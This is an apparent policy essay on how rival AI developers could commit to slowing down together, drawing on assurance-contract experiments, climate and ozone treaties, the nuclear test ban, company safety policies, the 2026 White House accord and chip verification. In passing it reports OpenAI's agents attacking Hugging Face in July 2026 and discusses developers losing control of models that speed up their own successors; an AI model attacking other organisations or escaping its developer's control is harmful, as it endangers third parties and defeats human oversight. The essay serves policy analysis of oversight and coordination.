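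The same three economists tested bonuses for crowdfunding in an earlier experiment (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021, *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*). They put students into groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned what the project would be worth to them, between 20 and 100 dollars. If the group missed its target, everyone got their contributions back, plus a 20% bonus in some versions.

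| Bonus if the group missed its target | Projects funded | Average shortfall when funding failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 dollars |
| 20% on all contributions | 60.5% | 29 dollars |
| 20% on contributions in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 dollars |

Every project was worth much more to the group than it cost, but most failed without a bonus. Students who saw little money come in during the first minute were less likely to contribute in the second. When contributions at any time in the two minutes earned a bonus, many students waited until the last few seconds, and some groups just missed the target. Paying bonuses only for early contributions reduced the cost of the bonuses. The success rate was also higher, but that could be due to chance.

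In his Marginal Revolution blog post *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok says the lab tests show that refund bonuses work. He invented the mechanism and helped run the tests. The students in the crowdfunding experiment earned about $26 each, and it isn't obvious that a company would give up billions in revenue for a bonus that somebody could afford to pay.

If the foundation offered each signer a bonus of more than 2.5, the developers could also collude. They could secretly agree that one of them would refuse to sign while the other four collected the bonus, then split the money equally among all five. Each would get more than the 2 it gets from pausing.

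The sponsor also has to know roughly how much the parties want the agreement. Tabarrok considers a large group of people, each equally likely to value a project at any amount from 0 to 1. To maximize profit, the sponsor requires about half of them to sign, and the contract succeeds only half the time, even if the project costs nothing to build. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on LessWrong, argues for similar reasons that such contracts usually can't raise much money. Five developers are easier to find than thousands of anonymous donors, but a developer still has reason to hide how much it would pay for a pause.

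### What conditional promises can achieve in principle

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that, in theory, conditional promises can support almost any cooperative outcome. Its example is a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma, where each spouse does better by being aggressive. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. If both hire flexible lawyers, neither spouse gains by switching to a tough one, because the other's lawyer would then be aggressive too.

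The theorem covers any two-player game with a finite number of moves. It applies to every outcome, or lottery over outcomes, that gives each player at least as much on average as that player could guarantee if the other were trying to do the most harm. For each of these, some set of conditional promises makes it an equilibrium, even though both players remain free to make no promise. Kalai and colleagues say the same method works for more than two players if those punishing a defector can coordinate.

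Each of the five developers can guarantee itself 0 by carrying on. Conditional promises could therefore support all five pausing, which gives each 2, or four pausing while the fifth, chosen by lot, is exempt, which gives each an average of 1.6. For two parties, Kalai and colleagues describe a lottery that neither can rig. Each party puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope, and the first party wins if the numbers match, while the second wins if they differ. A party that picks its number at random has an even chance of winning whatever the other does.

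Conditional promises have to be worded carefully. If two shops each promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Two developers that each promise to do whatever the other does could keep their promises by both pausing or by both carrying on, so the promises don't settle which will happen. Kalai and colleagues avoid both problems by making each promise depend on the other side's promise instead of its eventual action. "I will pause if you have signed this same document" has a definite result whether or not the other developer signs.

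Nobody pausing is also an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that people will reach a good outcome. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office full of different contracts. A sale goes through only if both sign the same one, so they need to talk first. Kalai and colleagues also say that the devices in their proof are mathematical constructions, which may not be natural in real life. Private information makes a good outcome even harder to reach, so *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds promises to disclose a secret if the other side makes a suitable promise in return.

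### What the promises depend on

These results assume that the parties can see each other's promises and, once a contract is in force, whether the others are keeping it. In the two-player theorem, the promises have to be visible because each side's promise responds to the other's. If one of the five developers signs a contract and secretly carries on, it gets 4 instead of 2. A penalty of more than 2 would deter it if cheats were always caught, but if inspectors catch only half of them, the penalty has to be more than 4.

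The promises must also be binding. Tabarrok assumes that somebody can enforce the contract against signers who don't contribute and against a sponsor who doesn't pay the bonus. Companies in the same country can often rely on a court for this. Governments usually can't, so they need another way to deter violations.

Finally, everyone has to know who the parties are. A sixth developer left out of the five-party contract gets 5 without giving anything up, and in a real race it might also use the pause to overtake the others. But a contract that requires everyone who might ever build the technology to sign will never take effect.

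### When nobody knows how much is enough

People can sometimes cooperate without binding promises. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member €0.05, but if a group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, though neither was binding.

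Eight of the ten groups reached 150 chips, and in each of the other two a single student gave much less than pledged. In another version, the students knew only that they would lose between €10 and €20 if they failed, and all ten groups succeeded. In both versions, 98% of students gave at least as much as they had pledged. They had good reason to, because if the other nine bought 135 chips between them, the last student could avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on the missing 15. This was an assurance game, so it was enough for the students to tell each other what they planned to do.

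The results were very different when the students didn't know how many chips they needed. In two further versions, a spinning wheel set a threshold between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought their chips. All 20 groups missed it. They bought fewer than 80 chips on average, and at least three-quarters of the students gave less than they had pledged.

Within that range, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This was worth €0.15 to each student, or €0.20 with the usual €0.05 added. A chip that cost its buyer €1 was therefore worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the buyer, so the assurance game had turned back into a prisoner's dilemma.

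The amount of uncertainty matters. At the prices in this experiment, buying the last chip would have been worthwhile for the buyer if the threshold had been uncertain by less than about 16 chips instead of 100. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes a similar dividing line, where theory predicts success on one side and failure on the other. An uncertain threshold still seems better than none, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that it increases cooperation compared with having no threshold.

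Nobody knows how much AI development would have to slow to avoid a catastrophe, and estimates differ by far more than a few per cent. If developers are like the students, they may all endorse an ambitious slowdown, pledge less than it requires and then do less than they pledged. A contract can replace the unknown threshold with a known number of signatures, which the parties can count even if they can't agree on how dangerous AI is.

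### Two treaties

In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice say that most international environmental agreements require a minimum number of members. They ask why countries that could gain by free riding would accept such a requirement, and show that it can sustain an agreement among some of the countries. How well it works depends partly on which countries count toward the minimum and what happens to those that stay out.

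The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons, which were destroying the ozone layer. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries had ratified it, and those countries had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. This condition protected early members from acting almost alone, without requiring any particular country to join. The treaty entered into force on schedule at the beginning of 1989.

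A country could still have stayed out and benefited from others' protection of the ozone layer, so the protocol restricted members' trade in CFCs with non-members. In the five-developer example with a threshold of four, the fifth developer would gain 2 by staying out, so a trade penalty of more than 2 would persuade it to join. Barrett and Dannenberg say that such penalties can make every country want to take part, provided each is assured that the others will. The ratification threshold complements the trade penalty by giving early members that assurance.

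Other factors besides trade restrictions helped the protocol succeed. Industry was developing substitutes for CFCs, and American officials thought that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if it acted alone. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped to pay their costs. China and India joined after members agreed to create the fund. Eventually every member of the United Nations ratified the protocol. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, and in 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned type had risen. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again.

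The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, has a much stricter condition. It can enter into force only after 44 named countries have ratified it, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Its drafters wanted to include every country that might be able to build a bomb. But this gave each of the 44 a veto, including India, which had already said it wouldn't sign.

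In 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to be in the same position as the United States. That left nine of the 44 ratifications missing.

If the treaty had needed ratification by only four-fifths of the 44 countries, it would have entered into force in 2012, when Indonesia became the 36th to ratify. But the United States and China would still have been free to test, and most of the countries bound by the treaty had no nuclear weapons. A lower threshold is of little use if the countries that matter most can stay out of the treaty. The Montreal Protocol partly avoided this problem by counting shares of consumption, so a large consumer's ratification counted for more.

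The test ban has also had some effect without entering into force. The nuclear powers that signed it stopped announcing tests, and between 1999 and 2023 only North Korea announced any. An international network of stations detected all six of North Korea's tests. But inspectors can't visit the site of a suspected explosion until the treaty enters into force, so the missing ratifications make small or doubtful explosions harder to investigate.

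## Conditional commitments in frontier AI

AI developers have published several conditional promises, but hardly any resemble an assurance contract. Most of the conditions concern the developer's own models, and some let a developer do less if a rival does less.

### What triggers each promise

Many developers promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, for example if it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls these if-then commitments and compares them to the rough first version of a product. They are often vague and openly provisional, and he expects companies to improve them as they learn. He thinks this approach may be the best hope of reducing the risks in time, because mature research on the risks could take decades. But rivals have little reason to rely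 on a promise that a company can revise whenever it likes.

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Under this clause, the expectation that someone else will build AGI is a reason to stop competing. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it has never publicly used the clause. The promise would also work badly if everyone made it, because two careful companies that each thought the other was about to succeed would both have to stop and offer to help.

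Other clauses let a company loosen its safeguards when rivals lack them. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has actually changed, and it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy made a similar allowance, on the grounds that if a rival went ahead without safeguards, Anthropic would add little to the risk by lowering its own. This is the "it makes no difference" version of the argument. In February 2026, Anthropic also stopped promising to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

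In March 2026 protesters in San Francisco demanded the opposite kind of commitment: they wanted the head of each leading developer to promise to pause if the other leading developers did too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had reportedly said in January that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. His condition is much harder to meet than the protesters' because it gives every country a veto, as the nuclear test ban treaty did for 44 countries.

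A company that promises to pause if its rivals do gives up almost nothing unless they agree, so a refusal is evidence about its motives. Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. He suspects that Amodei would still oppose one, which would mean that rivals aren't Anthropic's only reason for continuing.

### How one defection spreads

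Suppose five developers have the same safeguards, and each will drop some of them if any other does. One developer drops its safeguards because it doesn't believe in the danger. The other four may now do the same, though all four would have kept theirs if the first had.

A false alarm can also trigger a developer's clause. Suppose each of the developer's four rivals has a 5% chance every year of releasing something that looks badly protected, whether or not it is. If these events are independent, the chance of the clause being triggered is about 19% within one year and about 64% within five.

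OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the offending rival limits how far it can lower its own safeguards. If one developer's safeguards drop from 90 to 40 on some scale, developers with OpenAI's clause can lower theirs to 41 but no further. The least careful developer would still set the standard for all of them.

Such a clause is easiest to defend when the danger is misuse. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, refusing the same request may protect nobody. But this defence fails when the danger is a developer losing control of its own model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, another company that loosened its controls in response would only have made a second attack more likely.

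A failed promise to pause together leaves everyone where they were, whereas a loosening clause can leave everyone with weaker safeguards than before.

### The pacing proposals

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 people eventually signed. The employees warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and observed that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

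The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. None of them promised to slow down, even on the condition that others did too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

Amodei took this up in September with a three-step plan. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He took the idea of embedded evaluators partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In November he proposed five principles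 for American legislation, which overlap with the first step. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises them.

| Proposal | What Anthropic had done by early December 2026 | What others had done |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (first step and third principle) | Admitted a team in October | OpenAI promised the same; six companies agreed to hire outside auditors or evaluators |
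| Agreement among companies in democracies (second step) | Called for it | OpenAI proposed shared limits, but nobody had agreed on any |
| Coordination with China (third step) | Called for it, with chip controls | The two governments were talking, but not about limits on pace |
| Compulsory risk assessments, including before training and internal use | Published risk reports | OpenAI and sometimes Google published them too |
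| Compulsory tests and audits, with power to block a model | Let outsiders test its models | The main developers did too, but the White House gave no agency such power |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one | Began testing a wait of 14 days | No rival was known to have matched it |
| Safeguards that rise with capability, with power to block training | Delayed its next big training run | OpenAI proposed capability thresholds |

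Only the first proposal, embedded evaluators, has produced a clear promise from a rival, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying it out. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers and office space, but can't see customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can remove narrowly defined information, and METR can object in public without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's report on biological and chemical weapons, needs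 the company's approval to publish.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. But rivals then have to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of the evidence for it. They may also doubt METR's independence, because Anthropic chose METR to do the assessment.

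The waiting period is the proposal most directly aimed at pace. It is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can study them. Regulators could extend it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The leading American companies are within about three months of each other, so a company that waited 60 to 90 days while its rivals did not could lose its whole lead. This may explain why Anthropic is testing a wait less than a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to require.

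Even full waits would add up slowly. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, gaining one year would take four to six generations of models. The real number would probably be higher, since researchers can do other useful work while they wait.

### The accord and the dialogue

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee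 all of this.

The accord is a page long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so one company's clean audit may mean something different from another's. It also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

The White House has since added deadlines to the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have board committees meet by then. These deadlines make the accord easier to judge, because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor.

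The American and Chinese governments have agreed to less. Their talks began in September, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). In November, before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and set up the planned hotline for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

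After the meeting Bessent announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Bessent also said human involvement wouldn't affect the competition for AI supremacy. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November, four days before Bessent spoke, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad.

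Four questions help to compare these arrangements with the promises that companies have made on their own.

| Arrangement | Whom does it bind? | What triggers it? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI | A careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | Reputation |
| OpenAI's loosening clause | OpenAI | A rival releases a risky system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Reputation |
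| Anthropic's 2026 policy on pausing | Anthropic | Serious danger, if it has a significant lead | Anthropic, with some outside review | Reputation |
| Mutual pause | Nobody yet | The other leading developers pause | Undecided | The others start again |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic; OpenAI has promised | Nothing, it already applies | METR, subject to redactions | Public criticism |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Agreed dates | Auditors the companies hire | No set penalty |
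| US–China dialogue | Two governments, loosely | A serious incident | Nobody | Distrust |

The mutual pause is the only arrangement in the table in which one developer's restraint triggers another's. It also penalizes cheating, because a developer that breaks the pause can expect the others to resume development, but only if they find out.

### What exactly would they slow down?

The parties to an agreement have to specify what they are slowing. In reply to Amodei's September essay, Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might reduce misuse, but it would do little about Amodei's main worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

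OpenAI wants to limit capability itself. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers show they have enough safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI's leaders complain in it that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that their September pause put them at a real competitive disadvantage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay by Pachocki eight days earlier, which called for shared measures of progress.

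OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gave the right word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has begun publishing its progress, though this could help competitors.

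The measure gives a single number that is hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text. Choosing that text is difficult because a model that has already seen it in training will score too well. Companies that split words into different pieces also can't compare scores without adjusting them. Practice can make a model much better at hacking while hardly improving its ability to predict text. OpenAI accepts that developers would need other tests as well. For the first threshold, it proposes requiring them to show that they can reliably monitor what their models do.

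Shared measures could make an agreement easier even if nobody knows where the danger begins. Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments cooperated when they knew the threshold for disaster and failed when they didn't. With an agreed perplexity score, companies would at least know when they had broken their promise, though not whether the promise was strict enough.

### Competition law, outsiders and governments

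Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The US Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products could well do that. Arguing that competition is dangerous may not be a successful defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against its members competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court replied that exempting dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

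Offering a deal to a competitor can create antitrust risk, even if the offer is public. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts, offered on a call with investors to end a price war if the company's rival cooperated. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude. A promise to pause dangerous research if others do has a different purpose, but no court has said whether that difference is enough to make it legal.

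Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had delayed pollution controls by agreeing not to compete in developing them. AI companies could similarly call an agreement a safety measure while using it to protect their profits.

A law that imposes the same waiting period on every developer would avoid the antitrust problem because it involves no agreement between them. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Both need the government's help, as Amodei recognises. Without it, companies can safely copy each other's practices if each decides alone, which is roughly how the promise to admit evaluators spread from Anthropic to OpenAI.

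Developers outside an agreement could catch up with those inside. The White House accord doesn't include any Chinese companies or Thinking Machines, whose chief scientist signed the July statement. The Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders by restricting trade with them, and restricting access to chips could serve the same purpose in AI. But the United States restricts China's access to chips whether or not China slows down, so China can't regain that access by joining an agreement.

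Offering chips in return for verified restraint would give China a reason to join, though the United States couldn't easily take the chips back if China cheated. The offer may also be losing value. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. He added that China was probably many years behind.

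The American government may not want any limit. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so Amodei's second and third steps lack the support they need. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new federal task force due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027. Some members of Congress want much more than a report, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause.

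States could act in the meantime. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees. California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy that law and keeps another as its real policy. He worries that a less willing company could satisfy a similar law with paperwork alone.

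### Checking chips and data centres

Anyone who sets limits on AI needs to know whether developers are obeying them. Frontier training is easier to notice than most computing because it needs so many chips. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph a data centre of that size, and analysts can use its power lines and cooling equipment to roughly estimate how many chips it could hold.

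However, nobody can easily tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need records of what the chips had done. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are working on. Inspectors could then ask the chips' owner for records of its training runs and check whether these account for the fingerprints.

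Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5% of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 100 chips at random, they have a 99.4% chance of including at least one that was used for the run. Sampling wouldn't cover undeclared chips, so inspectors would also have to track chips from factory to buyer. This is possible because very few companies can make the most advanced chips, but chips that have already been smuggled would be missing from the records.

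Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 12,500 two years from now. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore become less strict every year.

An October 2026 proposal for a "hardwired pause" would have manufacturers make chips that can run AI models but can't train frontier ones. Inspectors could then concentrate on a few factories instead of watching every data centre. The pause would also be cheaper for developers, who could keep most of their revenue by continuing to sell AI services.

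It is hard to make a chip that can run large AI models but not train them. Slowing the connections between chips could hinder training, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but big models also need several closely connected chips to answer questions. Developers now do much of their training by letting a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes, and the attempts use the same kind of computation as ordinary use. Older chips would also still exist, so a pause built into new chips would take years to become effective unless governments controlled the old ones too.

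Some arms-control negotiators doubt that countries could verify an AI agreement at all, and verification has been an obstacle in earlier negotiations. In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where tests were hardest to detect from a distance. An AI agreement might likewise cover only what outsiders can see, such as very large new data centres, and leave out research that improves models on existing chips.

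Inspections can also expose secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it thought inspectors could learn confidential business information without catching many cheats. Anthropic worries about exposing secrets even to METR, an American nonprofit it chose and invited in. Anthropic would presumably show a Chinese inspector much less, and a Chinese developer would be just as reluctant to admit an American one.

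Inspectors may not need to see everything, though. Two rivals could check each other if their chips' records could prove, without revealing how their models work, that the chips had taken no part in a forbidden run. Researchers have proposed ways of doing this, but nobody has yet shown that these methods work across a frontier developer's data centres when the owner is trying to cheat.
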